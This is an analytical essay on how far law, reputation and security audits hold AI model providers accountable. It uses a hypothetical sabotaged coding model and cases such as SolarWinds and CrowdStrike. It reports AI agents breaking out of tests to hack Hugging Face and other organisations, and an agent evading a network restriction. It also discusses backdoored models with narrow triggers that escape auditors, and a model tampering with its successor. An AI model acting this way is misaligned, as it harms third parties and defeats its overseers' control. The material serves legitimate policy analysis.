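The European Union has made claims much easier for injured individuals. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if customers only reach it over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable.

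Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges may consider cybersecurity, updates and the product's ability to keep learning after release, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

The rules on evidence would help a victim of sabotage more than anything in American law. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to hand over relevant evidence. The provider can't refuse simply because its training records are confidential. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents or having the parties redact them (Cutajar, *Defective By Design*, 2026).

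If the provider still withholds the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one was likely. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. A claimant still needs some facts to start with, and the patient in the pump example might have no reason to suspect the model.

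Under the directive, a provider cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker exploited a weakness in its product. It may have a better defence in the development risk rule, which frees a manufacturer from liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A provider could support this argument with Lamerton and Roger's experiment, in which narrow secret loyalties got past auditors who could only question the model. The claimant would answer that access logs or training data might have exposed the tampering even if questions did not. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), states can depart from this defence only under strict conditions, so its scope may differ slightly between countries.

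Article 15 of the directive forbids manufacturers to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person by contract, so a consumer who clicked "I agree" keeps the full claim. But only human beings count as injured persons. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used professionally. The fictional company could recover none of its $20 million under these rules, because it is a company and its losses are financial.

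Its users would do little better. They could claim for family photographs that attackers deleted, but not for money stolen from their accounts. It is also unclear whether they could claim from the model provider. Legal 500 notes that bare source code is not a product under the directive, and the provider would argue that its agent only supplied source code. The users would reply that the agent itself was the defective product. Their position is clearer if the company built the model into its own app, because the model is then a component and its maker can be liable alongside the company. A company that compensates its users can try to recover the money from the provider under national law, but the contract's cap may apply again.

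Models already on sale on 9 December 2026 stay under the old law. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one. Because providers replace their leading models so often, the cutoff should matter less for them than for makers of pumps or cars.

Member states have to write the directive into their own laws by the same date. Jones Day counted ten that had published drafts by June 2026, when only Hungary had adopted a law. Matheson reports that Ireland had still not published a draft on 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. If a state is late, victims generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue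 the state for the delay.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have been more useful to businesses because it would have helped claimants, including companies, prove that a developer's fault had led to harmful output. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). This leaves business customers in Europe with national law. German courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by negligence. French courts do so more readily, but they generally don't let one party to a contract sue the other in tort for failing to perform it.

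In October 2026, Britain's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its final report is due in late 2027.

### Suing OpenAI over what its models do

Two lawsuits against OpenAI show how a plaintiff can sue a provider without being its customer. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County (Legal Newsline, *Florida accuses OpenAI, CEO of deceptive practices*). The state accuses OpenAI of negligence and deceptive trade practices, largely over harm to children (Gold, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*). It also argues that ChatGPT is a defective product and a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for minors into its products.

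On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm still described the request as pending in early November. A state can ask for far more than a customer can. Florida doesn't need a contract or a financial loss of its own, because its law allows the attorney general to act in the public interest.

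Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the second suit on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. It concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

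Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and California's computer crime law gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the affected computers. LASST is neither, so it relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law and says that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law can win only court orders and the return of money the defendant took from them, so LASST would receive no damages even if it won. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST is asking the court to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and to order changes in how the company develops its models.

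The suit also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that under this section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system acted autonomously. So if a misaligned model had tampered with the training of its successor, the provider could not defend itself by blaming the earlier model. It could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

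### Hacking law and the Hawley–Murphy bill

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets anyone who has lost at least $5,000 sue a person who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. It is of little use against a careless developer, because in 2001 Congress ruled out claims for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". In 1999 Toshiba had agreed to a settlement worth about $2 billion with laptop owners who sued under the act over a fault that could corrupt files on floppy disks.

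The exclusion doesn't protect someone who does damage on purpose. A customer could sue an engineer under the act for deliberately making a model insert security holes, but the engineer is unlikely to have $20 million. To hold the provider liable, the customer would have to persuade a court that the engineer's intent was also the company's. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states has taken the view that an AI agent cannot itself violate the act but that the party behind it might.

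Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close part of this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its terms. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offenders.

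Congress had not passed the bill by early November, when Dickinson Wright wrote about what would happen if it did. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products, has not become law either.

Hawley argues that AI companies should pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do, and that this would make them train agents more carefully. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he also objects to companies that warn the public their products may escape control and then refuse responsibility when that happens. Other Republicans at his September Senate hearing worried more about falling behind China.

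RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares developer liability to making a carmaker pay when robbers use one of its cars to get away. This is a good objection when a criminal directs the agent, but in the Hugging Face incident the agents chose the target themselves while OpenAI was testing them. The comparison also fails for sabotage, because the customer has done nothing wrong and the product was already faulty when it arrived.

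A more difficult objection, raised by participants at the Washington discussion that Keith reported, is that one should not assume criminal intent merely because an agent has broken the law. The bill addresses this by making developers liable when they have "reason to know" what an agent can do, but a rule that depends on knowledge may discourage companies from looking too closely at their own models. Strict liability removes that incentive, though it would also make careful companies pay for failures that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Under either rule, a developer may lack the money to pay for a catastrophe, so participants discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that requires American nuclear plants to carry cover.

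The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help with the password-reset page, since the agent only wrote bad code and human attackers did the hacking. A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 comes closer. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), it would expose developers to negligence and strict liability claims for financial harm as well as injury, and would stop courts from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. If Congress passed those provisions, the fictional company could argue that neither the economic-loss rule nor the liability cap in its contract applied. But Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Stone wrote about it.

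### When a provider misdescribes its own security

A provider can also become liable for what it says about its security, even if nobody can show that weak security led to sabotage. SolarWinds is the closest precedent. The company had published a statement on its website describing strong passwords, tight access controls and secure software development. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that employees knew the statement was untrue and that investors had been misled.

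In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had described the attack after discovering it. He let the fraud claims about the website statement continue because the SEC had alleged specific gaps between the company's public description and what its staff wrote to one another. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, before trial, and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

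The ruling still gives lawyers some guidance. A detailed public claim about access controls can support a fraud case if internal messages contradict it, whereas a vague assurance that the company takes security seriously usually can't. Model providers publish many details about how they protect their weights, so they may be more exposed to fraud claims than companies that say little. Securities law protects investors, however. SolarWinds' shareholders settled their own suit for $26 million, but a customer that had installed the malicious update and owned no shares was not entitled to any of it.

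The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can act on customers' behalf. In 2025 it settled claims that the web-hosting company GoDaddy had misled customers about the security of their websites. GoDaddy had to set up a proper security programme and stop misrepresenting its security, but the order did not compensate its customers. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling had made refunds harder to obtain by barring the FTC from using its usual route through the federal courts to recover money.

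An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in late September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation could uncover records that no customer could obtain, although the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official who took part in the Washington discussion, expects regulators to focus on the company's conduct rather than the model. A provider that sincerely believed its training was secure, and had reasonable grounds for saying so, would have a good defense even if someone had sabotaged its model.

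American government customers can use a stronger law, the False Claims Act, under which a supplier that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses. The government maintained that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the systems. The fictional company, as a private buyer, would have to prove ordinary fraud by showing that the provider knew its statement was false, that the company reasonably relied on the statement, and that the company suffered a loss as a result.

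### Could the fictional company prove that sabotage caused its loss?

Fraud is therefore the fictional company's best claim if somebody senior at the provider knew, because it is the claim most likely to survive both the economic-loss rule and the cap. If it succeeds, the company could seek the full $20 million. If a foreign agent altered the model without management's knowledge, the company has only its contract claim and can recover at most $600,000.

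If the provider's executives learn of the tampering but keep selling the model without telling customers, they may be committing fraud by concealment from then on, even though someone else carried out the sabotage. The company would then want to know whether the agent wrote the password-reset page before or after the provider found out. Only the provider's internal messages are likely to settle this.

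Even with proof that someone altered the model, the company must show that the alteration, and not an ordinary mistake, caused the missing check. Civil claimants generally have to prove this is more likely than not. Suppose a clean model leaves out the check on 2% of such pages and the sabotaged one on 3%. Two of every three flawed pages from the sabotaged model would have been flawed anyway, so the chance that sabotage caused this flaw is only one in three. If the clean model fails at rate b and the sabotaged model at rate s, the chance is (s − b)/s, which exceeds one half only when s is more than twice b. American courts have used the same test for drugs and chemicals that raise the risk of a disease people also get without them.

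A saboteur who keeps the model's bug rate within the normal range, like the operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, would therefore make it nearly impossible for any single victim to prove its case. A narrow trigger would be easier to prove once somebody found it. If the model left out the check on 40% of pages when the company's name appeared in the code, and on 2% otherwise, the chance that sabotage caused the flaw would be 95%. The company could measure those rates by running the same request thousands of times with and without its name. But it would need access to the version of the model that wrote the page, which the provider may have retired by the time attackers find the gap.

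## Does the fear of losing business keep a provider honest?

A customer that can't prove its case can still stop paying and warn others. Many buyers count on this because they think a company with billions of dollars in future sales would be foolish to risk them by cutting corners.

### What a seller has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that reasoning holds. They consider a seller whose customers cannot judge a product before buying it. To isolate the effect of lost business, they leave out the courts and assume that managers do not value honesty for its own sake. They also assume that if the seller cheats one customer, all the others know by their next purchase and stop buying.

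Even then, a seller whose price only just covers its costs will cheat, because it makes no profit from its customers and loses nothing when they leave. The threat works only if customers pay more than good quality costs to produce. An honest seller then earns a profit every year, and an endless yearly profit is worth that profit divided by the interest rate, r. A cheat earns a larger profit once, a year from now, which is worth that profit divided by 1 + r. Honesty pays as long as

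profit from one year of cheating ÷ profit from one honest year < (1 + r) ÷ r

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21. Suppose a provider makes $250 million a year from its business customers after all costs, which at 5% is worth $5 billion. It could make an extra $50 million this year by skimping on the controls that protect its training runs. Cheating would then bring in 1.2 times its honest profit that year, far below 21 times, so it has a strong financial incentive to stay honest.

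Klein and Leffler add that money a seller can't recover by closing down also helps to keep it honest. Money spent on a training run is a good example, since few buyers would want the weights of a provider whose customers had left. A company with many products, such as Microsoft or Google, may have more to lose, because customers who feel cheated over one product may abandon the rest. However, probably few customers would give up their email over a flaw in a coding agent.

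Price competition weakens a provider's incentive to stay honest. Rivals give dissatisfied customers somewhere to go, but they also push down prices, which leaves the provider less future profit to protect. Klein and Leffler's mechanism also fails if a dishonest seller can expand its sales enormously at almost no cost. That is a danger with ordinary software, which costs next to nothing to copy, but a model provider needs chips for every answer, so it can't suddenly sell a hundred times as many.

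### When customers may never find out

Klein and Leffler note that if customers are slow to hear of cheating, or forget it, a seller needs a larger profit to keep it honest. *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, a later extension of their model, covers buyers who spot flaws only some of the time. The simplest way to allow for this is to let p stand for the chance that skimping leads to a failure that somebody notices and traces to the seller. Care then pays only if

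p × future profit lost > money saved by skimping

If a provider could save $50 million by cutting corners but would risk $5 billion in business, the chance of losing that business has to exceed 1% to deter it. For a provider that skimped on reliability, the chance would be well above 1%, because thousands of customers notice an outage within minutes and know whom to blame.

For sabotage, p is the product of several smaller chances. Suppose weaker controls create a 20% chance that someone tampers with the model to harm one customer. Suppose also that the customer would have a 10% chance of noticing a problem and, if it did, a 20% chance of tracing it to the provider. Then p is 0.4%, and a manager who cared only about profit would take the $50 million. If the customer bought the model through another firm, p could be even lower, because the customer might blame that firm.

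Delayed discovery also favours the provider, because the savings accumulate before any loss occurs. If the provider saves $50 million a year and the sabotage could come to light only after five years, p has to exceed about 5.5%.

More victims would raise p quickly. In the example, each victim has a 2% chance of noticing the sabotage and tracing it. If each investigates independently, three victims are enough to raise p just above 1%, and two hundred raise it to nearly 20%. A saboteur who uses a trigger to harm only one or two customers therefore avoids detection and also weakens the provider's financial reason to look for the sabotage.

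### What discovery has cost other companies

The calculation assumes that a provider loses all its future profit once customers find out. Companies that have suffered public security failures have lost much less.

Economists often measure the damage by comparing a company's share price in the days around an announcement with what the wider market's movements would have predicted. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) does this for hacks that exposed personal information. When hackers took financial data such as card numbers, shares fell by about 1.1% over three days. After other hacks they fell by about 0.2%, too little to distinguish from chance. These figures come from a 2020 presentation of the research, which also reports that sales growth in the following years was 3.2 percentage points lower than at similar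 companies, though the evidence for this is statistically weak. Rivals' shares also fell, by about 0.4%, so investors seem to have seen a hack as bad news for the whole industry rather than an opening for competitors.

Other researchers find smaller losses. *Much Ado about Nothing*, by Richardson, Smith and Watson, puts the average at under 0.3%, with a few catastrophic exceptions. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, finds an average fall of 0.89% for incidents from 2012 to 2022. That fall is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similar companies' shares moving together. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%.

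In one sample of listed companies, share prices fell by about 0.8% after attacks that took systems offline, but by only 0.04% after attacks on integrity, the category that includes sabotage. The difference may only mean that the integrity attacks in the sample did little damage. Shares of companies that hid an attack fell by about 3.6% in the month outsiders uncovered it, compared with 0.7% for companies that disclosed an attack themselves. If these figures are right, a company loses less on average by hiding an attack when the chance of discovery is below about 19%. The figures probably exaggerate the penalty for concealment, because companies tend to hide their worst attacks.

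Some managers have made this calculation openly. Cal State Long Beach's *Data breaches harm companies, but not in the way you might think* quotes Jason Spaltro, a head of information security at Sony, as saying in 2007, "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at Sony's film studio and published its executives' emails.

### Did customers leave SolarWinds and CrowdStrike?

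Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do. SolarWinds also published the rate at which customers actually renewed their annual maintenance contracts. The rate was above 90% in 2020. After the backdoor in its Orion software was discovered that December, the company forecast a rate in the low to mid 80s for 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But 87% renewed in the first quarter, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack*, and 88% renewed over the whole year, according to StatementDog's transcript of a call with investors. By the end of 2022 the rate had reached 93%, according to Insider Monkey's transcript of a later call.

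New customers were harder to win. SolarWinds' revenue from new licences in the third quarter of 2021 was about 26% lower than a year earlier. The company attributed about 11 points of the fall to its move towards subscriptions and the rest to the attack and the pandemic, according to AllMind's transcript of that quarter's call. Total revenue fell by only 1.9%, according to Fortune (2021). In its *Form 10-K* for 2024, SolarWinds still names the attack as the only cybersecurity threat that has materially affected it. The filing also records an agreement to sell the company at $18.50 a share, or roughly $3.2 billion for all the shares.

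CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 was far more visible than SolarWinds', yet CrowdStrike reported 97% gross retention in the quarter ending January 2025, meaning it kept 97% of the recurring revenue from its existing customers, not counting anything extra they bought. It reported annual recurring revenue of $4.24 billion at the end of that quarter, up 23% in a year, and $4.66 billion six months later.

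The outage did slow the company's growth somewhat. Webull, summarising CrowdStrike's annual report, mentions longer sales cycles, more customers leaving, and packages of discounts and additional software for affected customers. Net retention, which includes extra purchases, fell to 112% from 119% a year earlier, according to Latka, a business data firm. Companies calculate retention figures themselves, and auditors don't normally check them as part of the accounts.

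The SolarWinds and CrowdStrike figures suggest a much smaller loss for the invented provider. Suppose discovery costs it 4% of its future profit, roughly the effect of losing a few percentage points of renewals for good. It then loses $200 million instead of $5 billion, and p has to exceed 25% for care to be worth its cost. If discovery costs less than 1%, care is never worth its cost, even when customers are certain to find out.

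| Share of the $5 billion lost on discovery | Loss | p needed for care to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | 1% |
| 20% | $1 billion | 5% |
| 4% | $200 million | 25% |
| 1% | $50 million | 100% |

The lower rows may be too pessimistic about sabotage. SolarWinds was the victim of a foreign intelligence service, and CrowdStrike made a mistake. Customers might well be less forgiving if a provider's leaders had ordered the harm. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost most of its clients within months in 2002, after prosecutors charged it with destroying documents about its client Enron. The firm had little to sell besides a trustworthy signature. Lost trust was only part of the cause of its collapse, because the conviction that followed also barred it from auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had almost disappeared.

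Customers may also stay because leaving is expensive, whatever they think of the supplier.

### Revenue at the AI companies since July 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The published figures do not show customers leaving either company in large numbers afterwards, but they are poor evidence of whether this happened.

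The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. On 29 September Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and no auditor checks it. The two figures imply growth of 75% in under seven weeks, so they probably measure different things or refer to different dates.

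The figure for Anthropic is even less useful. Reuters reported on 17 August, citing a single source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, so customers had almost no time to react before the month ended.

Revenue can also rise while customers leave, if those who stay spend more. Customer counts would be a better test, but the best-known ones are old. Anthropic claimed more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, and OpenAI claimed more than a million that November. Neither figure shows how many of those customers renew. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish audited annual accounts, but their sales of model access are hard to separate from their other sales.

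Investors do not seem alarmed. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors had not yet agreed to that valuation.

The incidents also harmed outsiders rather than the companies' own customers. A business that learned its coding agent had been working against it would have a stronger reason to leave than one that read about an attack on somebody else.

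### Pauses and a withheld model

Providers have also given up time and sales over safety. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares its models for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

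OpenAI went further after an agent got around a network restriction during training on 20 September. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any operation that let them use tools. It promised to resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests.

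OpenAI held back while its rivals were launching, which is hard to explain if a provider thinks only of next month's sales. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later.

A provider that thinks further ahead might do the same out of self-interest. If a model oversteps its limits in the company's own tests, it will probably do so with customers too, so p is close to 100%. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and official investigations, so it is impossible to say how much of its caution came from fear of losing customers. GPT-6.1 Astra is still the best evidence that a provider will act on a problem before customers encounter it. But the company could see that problem in its tests, and a competent saboteur would try to keep its sabotage from showing up there.

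### Promises that depend on competitors

A provider can also commit itself in advance by publishing rules for its own conduct. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

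Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors pushed ahead. The argument is reasonable, but it would also justify abandoning almost any burdensome promise in a competitive market.

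Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft. He told TIME he worried that replacing fixed thresholds with looser judgements could let danger grow gradually, without any single moment that raised the alarm. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

Customers do not appear to have punished Anthropic. The company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February, and Reuters' source put it at more than four times that at the end of July. Most businesses were presumably paying for a capable model, and few had chosen Anthropic because it might one day stop training.

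An earlier and smaller revision bears more directly on sabotage. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards to a model, it narrowed the security standard for that level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the standard no longer covered theft of the model's weights by employees who already had access to systems that handled them. The standard concerned theft rather than tampering, but an employee with that access is also well placed to tamper.

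In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

Promises that don't require a company to fall behind its rivals have fared better. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

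Klein and Leffler suggest government standards for markets where contracts are expensive to write and enforce and the temptation to cheat is strong. A legal rule would also answer Anthropic's objection, since a company would not fall behind rivals that had to obey the same rule. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September.

### People who do not share the loss

Losing business hurts the provider, but most potential saboteurs would feel little of that loss. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of the provider's shares, and discovery of the sabotage would cut their value by 5%. The engineer would lose $100,000, and a foreign intelligence service could easily pay more. The engineer may fear prison or dismissal, but those deterrents also depend on somebody finding out. An outside attacker loses nothing when the provider's customers leave, and a hostile state might welcome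 it. A misaligned model that tampers with its successor has no salary or shares to lose.

Even chief executives may be well protected. Kamiya and colleagues found that chief executives' total pay did not change significantly after hackers took customers' financial data, though the share paid as bonuses fell by about five percentage points.

A seller whose owners want something other than profit can deceive its customers even at the risk of losing sales, as the Swiss company Crypto AG did. It sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines to read customers' messages. The owners valued the messages far more than the sales. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, and a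 newspaper published detailed allegations in 1995. Several governments then suspended or cancelled their contracts, but according to the CIA's own history, Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The company stayed in business until 2018.

There is no evidence that any AI provider has such an owner, and Crypto AG's customers had fewer suppliers to choose from. But the case is a rare example of a supplier's deliberate sabotage later becoming public in detail, and the sabotage continued for decades despite the loss of customers.

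People who think reputation keeps providers honest can reply that a provider can guard against sabotage even if its employees and attackers don't share its losses. Banks buy vaults because robbers don't care about bank profits. A provider that fears for its business will likewise check its staff, limit who can change training data and keep records of who did. This is a good reply, and it explains why providers spend money on security.

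How much they spend on preventing sabotage still depends on p. In the earlier example, weak controls led to a 0.4% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $20 million. A provider that cared only about profit would pay up to $20 million for controls that removed the danger completely, and would reject the set that cost $50 million.

The fear of theft may make up part of the difference. A rival that stole the weights could take sales away directly, even if no customer ever heard about the theft, so a provider has good reason to restrict and record access to the weights. Some of those controls would also hinder a saboteur. Other controls that matter for sabotage, such as searching training data for planted documents, do nothing to stop a thief, so a provider has to justify them by the danger of sabotage alone.

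## What do security certificates and audits check?

A customer can't see how much a provider spends on protecting its training runs, so it asks for an outside assessment. Before signing a $600,000 contract, the fictional company's security team would normally ask for the provider's SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the provider's security controls. Many businesses refuse to buy software without one.

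### A SOC 2 audit from start to finish

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, and only a licensed accounting firm can issue one. The provider picks and pays the firm. It also writes the description of the system that the firm will examine, which might include its business products but leave out the machines on which it trains models. The report must cover security, and the provider chooses whether it also covers availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

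The institute publishes general criteria for each subject, for example that an organisation should limit access to people who need it. The provider writes its own controls to meet them, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to its software. The auditor judges whether the design of these controls suits the criteria and, in a Type II report, whether staff followed them over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single day.

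Suppose a provider changed its software 3,000 times in six months. The auditor might pick 25 changes, ask for the record of each, and check that a second engineer approved it. Auditors also sample records for new staff, departing staff and security alerts. They interview employees and inspect the settings of important systems. If 2 of 25 departing employees still had active accounts for a week after leaving, the auditor lists this as an exception, and the provider can add an explanation.

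The auditor gives an opinion, with what accountants call reasonable assurance, on whether the controls were well designed and worked throughout the period. The opinion can be favourable despite several exceptions, so a careful customer also reads the test results. If the problems are serious, the auditor qualifies the opinion or gives an adverse one. There is no pass mark or certificate, although salespeople often talk of "SOC 2 certification".

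Accountants restrict these reports to the provider, its customers and others who know enough to understand them, and providers usually ask for a confidentiality agreement. A customer that found a worrying exception could question the provider but could not warn other customers. Some companies also publish a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion but not the tests. After the audit period ends, customers often have to rely on the provider's own letter stating that nothing important has changed.

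### ISO certificates and FedRAMP

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The provider again picks and pays the auditor, who must belong to an accredited certification firm. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and the provider records which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. A certificate lasts three years, and the auditor does a shorter audit each year. Customers see the certificate and its scope, but the provider usually doesn't share the audit report.

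ISO 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to the management of AI. It asks organisations to assess how their systems affect people and to record where their data came from. The auditor checks that staff keep these records, not that the data are harmless. If someone planted malicious code in a public repository and the provider collected it, the provider's record of its source could still be accurate.

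FedRAMP is the US government's security programme for the cloud services it buys. An accredited assessor, normally hired by the provider, tests each service against a government catalogue of controls, 323 at the Moderate level and 410 at the High level. The controls include detecting unauthorised changes to software. Government officials read the evidence, decide whether to authorise the service, and keep receiving security reports afterwards. FedRAMP comes closer than the other certificates and audits to Bovens's idea of accountability, because officials can ask questions and withdraw the authorisation. Private customers benefit only indirectly, since they can see that a service is authorised but usually can't read the evidence.

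### What the trust centres hold

Providers gather these documents on web pages called trust centres. Anthropic describes its trust centre as the central place for certifications and audit reports, such as its SOC 2 Type II report. The company announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's trust portal listed a SOC 2 Type II report for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, along with ISO 27001 and related certificates for cloud services and privacy. Google let anyone download its SOC 3 reports and ISO certificates, including ISO 42001, and gave its SOC 2 reports to customers. It also had FedRAMP High authorisation for some of its generative AI products. Microsoft ran a similar portal.

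Each certificate has its own scope, so a long list of them is less reassuring than it looks. Google's certificates mostly cover its huge cloud business, in which models are one product among many. A new coding agent may not be in the scope of any of them yet, particularly while it is in beta.

### Would an auditor catch a dishonest engineer?

Suppose an engineer secretly working for a foreign government adds poisoned examples to the coding agent's training data. The engineer has valid access, so they are correctly on the auditor's list of people with access. If the provider included its training systems in the audit and the addition was one of the 3,000 changes, a sample of 25 has a 0.8% chance of including it. If it did, the auditor would look for a second engineer's approval and find it, because the reviewer saw nothing odd in several hundred examples of ordinary-looking code. Checking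 all 3,000 changes would not help, since the auditor doesn't read the examples.

Auditors have a better chance of noticing changes that skipped review. If the engineer made ten such changes, a sample of 25 would have about an 8% chance of including at least one.

An auditor can confirm that the provider reviews who may alter a model's weights, but doesn't compare the finished weights with what an untampered training run would have produced. No SOC 2 criterion covers how a model answers, and testing its answers requires different methods and experts.

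Processing integrity is the subject closest to the customer's worry, because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate and authorised. An accountant can test a payroll system for this by recalculating the pay, but nobody can recalculate the right answer to most requests that a model receives. That may be one reason why OpenAI listed only the other four subjects when it described its report in 2025.

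SOC 2 is still useful. Accountants designed it to show whether a supplier handles its customers' data with ordinary discipline, and a provider that never reviews its access lists would be much easier to sabotage. But the auditor tests whether a company follows its controls, so the audit would not catch the dishonest engineer, who followed them.

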